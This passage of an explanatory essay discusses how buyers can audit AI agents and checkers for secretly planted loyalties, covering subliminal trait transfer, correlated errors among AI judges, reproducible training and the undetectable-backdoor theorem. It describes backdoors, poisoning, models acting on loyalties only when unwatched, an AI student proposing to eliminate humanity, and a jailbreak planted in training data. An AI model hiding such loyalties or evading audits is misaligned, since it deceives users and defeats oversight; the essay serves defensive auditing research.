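None of the experiments above tested this advice by comparing a checker from the agent's supplier with one from elsewhere. The case for an independent checker rests on reasoning and on precedents such as DigiNotar, where every public body relied on the same auditor. It also assumes that rival models are independent, but they may share errors or have passed traits to one another.

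Independent auditors usually have less access than the supplier, which has the weights, the training data and the records of who changed what. An outsider may get only a chat window, as the auditors in the Qwen study did. A trusted organisation could examine the supplier's material in confidence, as Wheeler proposed for commercial compilers.

A checker that is independent of the supplier can still favour somebody other than the user, because the organisation running it may have interests of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* warns that when developers' government business depends on a government's evaluation of their models, they have a reason to anticipate what the evaluator prefers.

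### Small models, artificial loyalties and better access

These experiments may be a poor guide to real agents. The largest model in the Qwen study has 32 billion parameters, and the model behind AuditBench's main results has 70 billion, both much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Researchers also created all the dispositions artificially. Sheshadri and colleagues think this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose problems developed gradually in training, but Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to detect than ones that learned to underperform by accident.

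Artificiality is a serious objection to tests for unintended flaws, but less so for secret loyalties, which are planted on purpose. The models' size and the narrowness of the loyalties tested so far are greater problems. A loyalty that is always active gives an auditor more chances to observe it, but a more capable model could be better at acting on its loyalty only when nobody is checking. The auditors were also limited. Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and much stronger models are now available. The percentages are therefore poor predictions, though the benchmarks remain useful for comparing auditing methods.

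The worst results also come from auditors who could see only a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider such tests inadequate for finding backdoors and secret loyalties, and say that looking inside a model can often reveal backdoors the tests miss. The evidence for this is mixed. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the hardest. The team in the underperformance game failed even with measurements of internal activity.

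Access to training data has a better record. Bricken and colleagues found that searching the data and examining the model's internals were both key to solving the game Marks and co-authors designed. In the Qwen study, inspecting the data turned up planted conversations without prior knowledge of the principal. If a supplier offers an auditor a choice between the two, these results favour the data.

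### Whether planted loyalties are easier to defend against

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes the case that defending against a planted loyalty is strictly easier than defending against misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model develops without anyone intending it. It gives five reasons:

- Defenders can repeat an attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves.
- An attacker will probably direct AI systems to do the technical work, so defenders can monitor what people ask those systems to do.
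- One attacker is unlikely to have subverted the models of several companies, so those models can check each other.
- Once defenders catch an attacker, they can stop that person from trying again.
- The list of plausible principals is short, with about 25 of high priority and 500 to 2,000 more if it includes every insider with access to training.

The first is, by the essay's own account, a weak claim about what is possible. The experiments bear most directly on the last. In the Qwen study, the simpler techniques revealed nothing until the auditor knew the principal, so a list of names is valuable. But Kwon cautions that checking each name is expensive, because favouritism shows only across many different situations. Suppose an auditor tries 25 names in 100 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination:

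25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 conversations

Anthropic's audit used about 2,100. A list of 2,000 names would take 4 million, although an auditor could begin with the likeliest combinations.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* agrees that attackers leave traces in data and logs, and that the threat of punishment can deter them. But an attacker who knows which audits are coming can keep adjusting the model until it passes, which an accident of training cannot do. "Strictly easier" is therefore too strong. No experiment has compared the two problems directly.

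Several of the five reasons also assume that the attacker is an intruder or a rogue employee whom the supplier wants to catch. They are much weaker when the supplier itself makes its agent favour its own products, because it controls the logs and the training data, and nobody inside it has a reason to look for the culprit. Deterrence would have to come from courts, regulators or customers.

Comparing models from different companies still works in that case. If two agents each favour their own supplier, they will recommend different hotels, which gives the user a reason to look more closely. A rival company has a motive to exaggerate what it finds, but anyone can repeat the test with the owners' names swapped.

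## Whether an AI checker is independent of the agent it checks

When one company's model checks another company's agent, it may overlook the agent's mistakes, because models from different makers can miss the same kinds of errors. Similarly, if two proofreaders both believe that "accommodate" has only one m, both will pass the misspelling, and their agreement will make the writer more confident that the text is correct.

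### How often two checkers miss the same thing

Take 1,000 occasions on which a hotel agent puts its supplier before the user, and two checkers that each miss 100 of them. If the misses are unrelated, the second checker overlooks only a tenth of the cases that the first one missed, so 10 escape both. More will escape if the checkers tend to fail on the same cases. When both have the same miss rate, p, the share that escapes both is

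p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same cases. The term p² is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. For p = 10%, the results are:

| Correlation | Calculation | Share that escapes both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% |
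| 1 | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% |

The second checker catches 90 of the 100 cases that the first one missed if their errors are uncorrelated, 45 if the correlation is 0.5, and none if it is 1.

Two checkers can share a planted flaw even if their misses on ordinary test questions have a low correlation. If somebody has trained both to ignore one hotel chain, both will miss every case involving that chain, even if their other misses are unrelated. The correlation is an average over the cases tested, so it can stay low if few or none of them involve the chain.

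### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and a company could use it to make a cheap checker from the same model that it sells as an agent. In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors showed that a student can acquire a preference that its training data never mention. They called this subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment, which Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes, went as follows:

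1. The researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 a preference for owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher write sequences of three-digit numbers, with no mention of owls.
3. They trained a student on the numbers.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal. It had chosen owls 12% of the time before this training, and chose them more than 60% of the time afterwards.

The experiment also worked with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity. An AI judge that inspected the training data did not find the hidden trait.

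Nothing passed between OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen in either direction. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Schneier's *Subliminal Learning in AIs* (2025), the effect occurs only if the teacher and student share a base model.

Cloud and co-authors also had a mathematical result that helps to explain this. It applies, under certain conditions, to a teacher and student that start with the same weights. Training the student on the teacher's output then moves its weights at least partly in the direction in which the teacher's weights had moved, whatever the output is about. The reason is that each weight affects many different answers. Imagine a model with only two weights, a and b, which both start at 1:

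number it writes = a  
liking for owls = a + b

Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights, say to 1.1. This increases its liking for owls from 2 to 2.2 and the number it writes from 1 to 1.1. Training a student with the original weights to write 1.1 then raises its a to 1.1. The student's liking for owls rises to 2.1, although its training data contained only a number. In a different model, liking for owls might be b − a, and the same training would lower it from 0 to −0.1.

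The same argument works in general. Suppose Δ is the change in the teacher's weights and J is the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the output. For small changes and a simple measure of error, a training step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and Δ is |JΔ|², which cannot be negative because it is a square. If the student starts from other weights, it has a different J, and the overlap is no longer guaranteed to be non-negative.

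Preferences may still pass between models without the guarantee, and experiments in 2026 gave mixed results. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models from the OLMo and Qwen families on numbers generated by each other, using preferences for cats, dogs and tigers. In all six combinations, the student's preference either fell or rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. They concluded that the preferences did not transfer between the two families.

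Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher model's preference for an animal could transfer to a different student model trained on numbers the teacher generated. They worked mainly with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They trained a control group of students on numbers from models without the preference, and counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in the control group did.

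| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base model, but sharing one makes it far more common and usually much stronger. Between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, the effect was mostly tiny, although the largest increase was 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it had damaged the student's general language ability, which a company would try to avoid. Tang and colleagues did thousands of training runs with many settings, so they could detect small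 or rare effects that the six combinations of OLMo and Qwen might not have shown.

Preferences crossed between models more easily when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. This way, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. But those probabilities can contain information about bears even when the text doesn't mention them. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation in one version of the experiment, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. They also cite two other studies from 2026 in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered text, though ordinary text leaves more room for hints than a list of numbers does.

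A checker built on a different base model is much less exposed to this problem, provided that its training data don't contain subtler hints. We don't yet know how much an inherited preference would affect checking. These experiments tested student models' answers about owls and bears, but not whether a checker that shares an agent's preference would overlook it in the agent.

### A comparison with Thompson's backdoor

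Reading the number sequences would not have revealed the preference for owls, just as reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed Thompson's backdoor. But the source code contained no trace of the backdoor, whereas the numbers must have carried the preference in some form, since the student model learned it from them.

To test whether the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the same frequencies. In Pythia models, the random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal lay in the frequencies. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. An auditor with a sample from an unbiased teacher could sometimes detect such a difference with statistics, but no statistical test could find the backdoor in the source code of Thompson's compiler, because the source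 contained no trace of it.

Thompson also designed his backdoor to copy itself exactly from one generation to the next. Subliminal learning can happen by accident, but it copies traits imprecisely. The student in the owl experiment still chose something other than the owl in nearly 40% of its answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports tests with 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, in which preferences for similar things also increased. Often one of these rose more than the preference the teacher had. A saboteur who used this method to make a checker favour one hotel chain might make it favour a competitor instead.

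Ancestry matters for both compilers and AI checkers, but for different reasons. A compromised compiler writes the next binary itself, so it can infect any compiler whose source code it recognises. A teacher model supplies only data, and their effect depends on the weights the student already has. Rebuilding a compiler from a clean binary removes Thompson's backdoor completely, while training a checker from an unrelated base model only makes it unlikely that the checker will inherit much from the agent.

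### Programs by different authors with the same mistakes

Models can also share flaws without exchanging data, because they learned similar things. Software engineers met this problem with N-version programming, proposed from the late 1970s, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished programs vote on each result. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

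In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Once a program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

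Twenty-three of the 27 programs gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. A programmer can recognise them from the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it doesn't. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of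 making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Changing the coding tool often made no difference. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, 87 failed on exactly the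 same tests.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting did much less to reduce mistakes that many programs shared. The 95th-percentile number of failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups.

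A broader study still supports choosing different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models attempt 224 programming problems. Choosing an answer by vote among five solutions raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the solutions came from one model, that share was below 30%.

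### The same wrong answers from different makers

An AI checker gives verdicts instead of writing programs, so evidence about how models answer questions is more directly relevant. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The random baseline is low because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the gap is large.

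Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The two best models on the market may therefore provide less of a second opinion than their different brands suggest.

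Larger panels do not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven makers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same amount of information:

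n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the result above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did practically as well as the whole panel. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, but Kohli estimates that their difficulty explains only about 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these questions.

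Kohli's judges included older models such as GPT-4o. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), though the true rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number. No voting method can find the right answer to a problem if none of the models has given it. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%, which shows that measuring checkers two at a time can underestimate how often a large group will fail together.

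A checker from a different model family helps less than might be expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often pairs of models both accept the same false statement. They tested 15 open models and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from another family reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

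The formula for joint misses helps to explain this. When two checkers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, it becomes

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, they both miss 4.2% of errors. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family, which lowers the correlation to 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. Replacing one with a checker that misses only 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.9%. A more accurate checker can therefore catch more honest mistakes than one from another family. This reasoning fails against sabotage, because a checker trained to ignore one specific thing can still score well on every test.

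### Judges that favour models like themselves

A model that judges another model's answers can be too lenient if both make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were right or wrong, without showing the judges the correct solutions. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy.

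An AI judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, so overrating another model need not be favouritism in the human sense. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, with judges overestimating models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider.

Judges can also overrate their own work. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names did little to prevent this, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that models judging descriptions of images tended to prefer their own, and it found signs that models of the Qwen family favour one another.

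Judges' bias towards their own answers varies so much that a general warning is not very useful to a buyer, who would need figures for the particular judge and agent. In *UDA* (2025), the bias ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some judges underrated their own answers. These studies also looked only at how judges rate the quality of answers, and a judge that is fair about medical advice might still miss an agent's bias towards its supplier.

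### Why Wheeler's test survives Knight and Leveson's result

Wheeler's test of a compiler also relies on a second program by different authors. Wheeler gives two reasons why Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine the test.

The students were all trying to write the same program, and some of them made mistakes in the same place. But a self-reproducing backdoor has to be written deliberately, so an unrelated compiler will not contain a matching one by accident.

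Knight and Leveson also used far more inputs. They looked for agreement over a million radar readings, any of which could expose a shared weakness, while in Wheeler's test the only inputs that matter are the source code of the suspect compiler and that of its parent.

Knight and Leveson's finding does apply in one case, where both compilers mistranslate this source code and happen to produce the same wrong result, which the test would not detect. Wheeler accepts that this is somewhat more likely than it would be if errors were independent, but he still considers it rare, because developers normally test a mature compiler on a large collection of programs that includes the compiler itself. It also doesn't affect his purpose, which is to find deliberate attacks, not to prove that a compiler is free of bugs.

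Only part of this argument carries over to AI checkers. Rival companies are unlikely to plant the same loyalty by accident. But an AI checker has to judge an endless variety of conversations, with no exact file to compare them with. An innocent bug in Wheeler's second compiler will usually cause a mismatch, which prompts somebody to investigate, whereas an AI checker that innocently overlooks a disloyal recommendation raises no alarm. An AI checker therefore has to be good at noticing sabotage as well as independent of the saboteur, and every other model on the market may share its blind spots.

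### What to ask about a checker's origin

Before relying on a checker, the buyer of a hotel agent could ask its supplier five questions:

- Which base model does the checker come from? If it is the agent's own, the checker is more likely to inherit traits through training data and to share the agent's mistakes.
- Did the agent, or a model related to it, write any of the training data? Reading a sample of the data won't answer this, so the supplier needs records of where they came from.
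- Who made the checker? If it is the agent's own maker, a single saboteur could reach both.
- Who owns the maker? Two brands can belong to one group.
- Who pays for the checking? A firm that the agent's supplier hires and pays may lose a customer if it reports a problem.

Researchers have measured how the base model, the training data and the maker affect the flaws that a checker and an agent share. The questions about owners and payment are based on ordinary reasoning about incentives, but they address conflicts of interest, which no comparison of base models would reveal.

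A supplier may refuse to say which base model its product uses, or may not know. Comparing the wrong answers that the agent and the checker give can then provide a clue. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no published connection between the two. Such a close match doesn't prove a common origin, but a buyer who found one between an agent and its checker would have good reason to ask about the base model again.

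An auditor can also test two checkers directly by giving both the same 200 examples of disloyal behaviour. If each checker misses 10%, about 2 examples will get past both when their errors are uncorrelated, and about 11 when the correlation is 0.5. The auditor has to know in advance that the examples are disloyal, and the result applies only to the kinds of disloyalty they include.

Gorbett and colleagues describe another test, which works even if nobody knows the right answers. The auditor asks each checker whether hotel A suits the traveller better than hotel B, and separately whether B suits the traveller better than A. If one hotel is better, a checker that answers yes to both questions must be wrong once. Two checkers that do this with the same pair of hotels share an error. In their experiments, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the questions,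 after a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes. The test exposes only contradictions, so two checkers that always prefer the supplier's hotel would pass.

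## Whether AI models can be reproduced and publicly logged

Testing an AI checker's verdicts does not show how its supplier made it, or whether every user gets the same version. Software developers can rebuild a program from its source code, and browser makers require certificates to appear in public logs. In principle, outsiders could likewise repeat an AI checker's training and compare the weights, and a public log could list every version in service.

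### Why the same sum can have two answers

Honest rebuilds of an AI model often differ, because computers round the result of nearly every calculation, and rounding makes the order of a sum matter. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits of each number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100  
100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, 100.4 becomes 100 each time, so both small numbers are lost. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. An ordinary laptop usually gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

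AI models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and combines the results, and different chips split it differently, which can change the rounded result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons results differ between chips. A chip can compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, or in two and round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different types of chip also produce different random numbers from the same starting value.

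Even on a single chip, a model can give two different answers to the same question. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and *CoRun* (2026) shows how the size of the batch can change the way the chip splits a sum. This changes the result only slightly, but a model chooses its next word by comparing scores, and a difference in the last digit can change which of two nearly tied words it chooses. The answers then diverge, because each word depends on the ones before it.

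In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". An AI checker could pass a borderline conversation in one batch and fail it in the next. An auditor who repeated the check and got a different verdict could not tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the difference.

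### Getting identical output from a model

He's solution was to make the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Within a year this had gone from a blog post to production software, according to *Vosti* (2026). Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode for it.

*CoRun* found that the fixed order slowed down every type of operation it measured, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead with the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own versions of these operations. The modes are also incomplete, since *Vosti* still found mismatches in both vLLM and SGLang after varying other conditions, such as how the software divides up a long prompt. Developers can also lose reproducibility by accident, because AI agents now rewrite these low-level operations to make them faster. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) points out that the usual tests accept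 a new version if its results are close to the old ones, even if they aren't identical.

An auditor can avoid much of this by copying the original conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that identical inputs produce identical outputs when the chip model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips are also the same. If the supplier records these details, an auditor who has the weights can reproduce a past verdict. A mismatch would suggest that a different or altered model produced the original verdict.

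### Repeating a training run

Training changes a model's weights in many thousands of small steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a rounding difference in the first step affects every later step. Even when developers publish their data and instructions, as with OLMo and Pythia, outsiders who follow the instructions get slightly different weights.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model called Open-1B so that anyone can repeat any step exactly. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order, and where chips differ, it makes all of them behave like the least capable one. A published starting value, 42, determines the order of the training text. Training ran for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens and took 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step, and the weights after every 100 steps.

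An auditor can start from the published weights, repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. A typical step took 28 seconds on the 48 GPUs, so it would take about 22 minutes on one H100. Repeating the whole run on one H100 would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for this reason, Donaghy and colleagues used only a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on ten tests, against OLMo's 61.5. The library that makes the arithmetic repeatable is also proprietary, so auditors depend on a tool from the company they are checking. An independent implementation that produced the same hashes would greatly reduce this problem, as a second compiler does in Wheeler's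 test.

Other methods repeat only a sample of the training run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to the saved weights by publishing the top hash of a hash tree. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments a verifier will repeat, so the developer can't prepare only those. The verifier accepts small differences due to rounding. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma combine occasional repeats with quick tests of the model's behaviour. Their method also lets a verifier ask whether particular data were part of the training. They tried it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A mathematical proof that the developer did every calculation correctly would be stronger, but according to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs are still impractical for routine training of large models.

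Samples are good at exposing a developer who faked much of the run, but may miss a small act of sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. At the average length of the documents in Open-1B's data, 250 of them contain about 340,000 tokens, and a typical step processed 4.7 million. Suppose an attacker adds all 250 to a single step and the backdoor still works. An auditor who repeats 1,000 steps at random will find that step with a probability of

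1,000 ÷ 80,957 ≈ 1.2%

If the attacker spreads the documents over 250 steps, the auditor's chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 80,957)^1,000 ≈ 95%

A careful attacker would therefore use as few steps as possible, and only a check of every step would be sure to find them.

These methods are also far from usable on the leading commercial models, which are much larger and whose makers keep their training data secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes handing the full record of a training run to a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors would repeat parts of the run. A supplier and a large customer could make a similar arrangement for an AI checker.

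### What a match would prove

If every step matched, an auditor would know that these weights came from this data and code. The audit would catch an employee who had secretly added training data or edited the finished weights, much as an independent rebuild of Orion would have exposed SUNSPOT.

Reproducing a model exactly would not help if the published data were already malicious, as the xz release archive was. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Anyone who repeated the training exactly would have reproduced the weakness.

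People can then read ordinary software's source code to find out what the program will do, but they can't find this out about a model by reading its training data. Open-1B's developers collected 332 million documents. Reading them at one per second would take more than ten years without sleep, and the reader would still not know what the model will do, because its behaviour results from the combined effect of all the documents and none of them contains a rule for choosing hotels. Training data can even pass on a preference that they never mention, as the experiment with owls showed.

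A model's weights are also hard to read. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the weights and the model's internal activity how it produces its answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a model chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it, but their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tools that looked inside models also had mixed results in AuditBench. A compiler's source code describes everything the compiler will do. Interpretability can give auditors useful leads, but it is far from providing such a description of a model.

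### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tools may never be enough to detect some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest company hired to train a bank's loan approval model could plant a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank could not detect the backdoor with any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

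The theorem has two versions. In the first, testers who can only give the model inputs and see its answers could not find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. This version applies to any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories, such as an AI checker that answers "pass" or "fail".

In the second version, the testers also have the weights and the training data, and they still cannot tell the altered model from an honest one. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This version covers just two simple kinds of model, neither of which resembles a modern language model.

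Later work found limits on what an outside attacker can do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers. If training can teach the model to recognise the triggers, a defender can use the same training procedure to learn them. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

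The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, and an auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything may have no such examples. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. It is therefore more reassuring about strangers who plant text on the internet than about a checker's own supplier.

### Whether the refutations of 2026 weaken the theorem

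The theorem assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved. The first version requires secure digital signatures. The second relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for one kind of model, and of the planted clique problem for the other. The planted clique problem is to find a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random network.

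In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a famous assumption of this general type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false, and stated that every method of solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps in the new method is roughly

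2^(n × log log n ÷ √log n)

with a constant factor in the exponent that the formula leaves out. If that factor is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 970,000, compared with 1,000,000 for trying every combination. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many results based on the old hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents if one adopts a weaker assumption from 1990.

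The backdoor theorem does not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new method is far from efficient in the theorem's sense. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that the P versus NP question, which asks whether any efficient method for 3-SAT exists, remains open.

Recent work on lattices is closer to the theorem's assumptions. On 30 November Anthropic published methods, found by one of its internal models, for solving some lattice problems faster on a quantum computer. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the methods work on lattices with a special algebraic structure and only at extremely large sizes, so they aren't a practical attack. The theorem relies on general lattices, which lack that structure.

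*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a manuscript that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, applies the method behind the October refutation to some related structured problems, but again gives no practical attack. Researchers still assume that the general problem, learning with errors, is hard. Vardi (2026) made this assumption in November in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*.

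The theorem therefore still held in early December 2026, but its lattice assumption is less secure than it looked a year earlier. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had just asked operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said that separate weaknesses their own researchers had found prompted the request. If general lattice problems turned out to be easy, testers could detect the backdoor that depends on them. But the first version would still work, because digital signatures can be built on other hard problems.

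### Defences that do not need to find the backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. One is for the client to train the delivered model a little more, but the backdoors in the first version of the theorem survive this. Another is to add random noise to every input, which disturbs the small changes that set off the backdoor. This works only if the client knows how large those changes can be, and too much noise makes the model useless.

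The third defence is to verify the training, including the random numbers it uses. The client can supply these numbers, or several parties can generate them together so that only one of them needs to be honest. Open-1B's training comes close to this, since all its random numbers follow from the number 42 by a published method. A dishonest trainer could still try many starting values and keep one that suited the attack. Taking the starting value from a public source after the developer has committed to the data and code would prevent this. SciCheck uses the same approach to choose segments.

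Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verification works best when the client already knows how the model should be trained and is buying only computing power. A company that buys an AI checker usually buys the supplier's expertise as well, so the supplier writes the training instructions that the verifier would enforce. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend also monitoring and restricting what a model does in use, assuming that nobody may ever be certain it is clean. For example, an AI agent that books hotels could be allowed to search freely but need the user's approval before paying.

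### Signed models and attested servers

Public logs instead address whether the model in use is the one outsiders have examined. The simplest tool is a signed hash of the weights file, which lets anyone who downloads the file check that nobody has altered it. But most people use AI models on the supplier's servers and never see the file.

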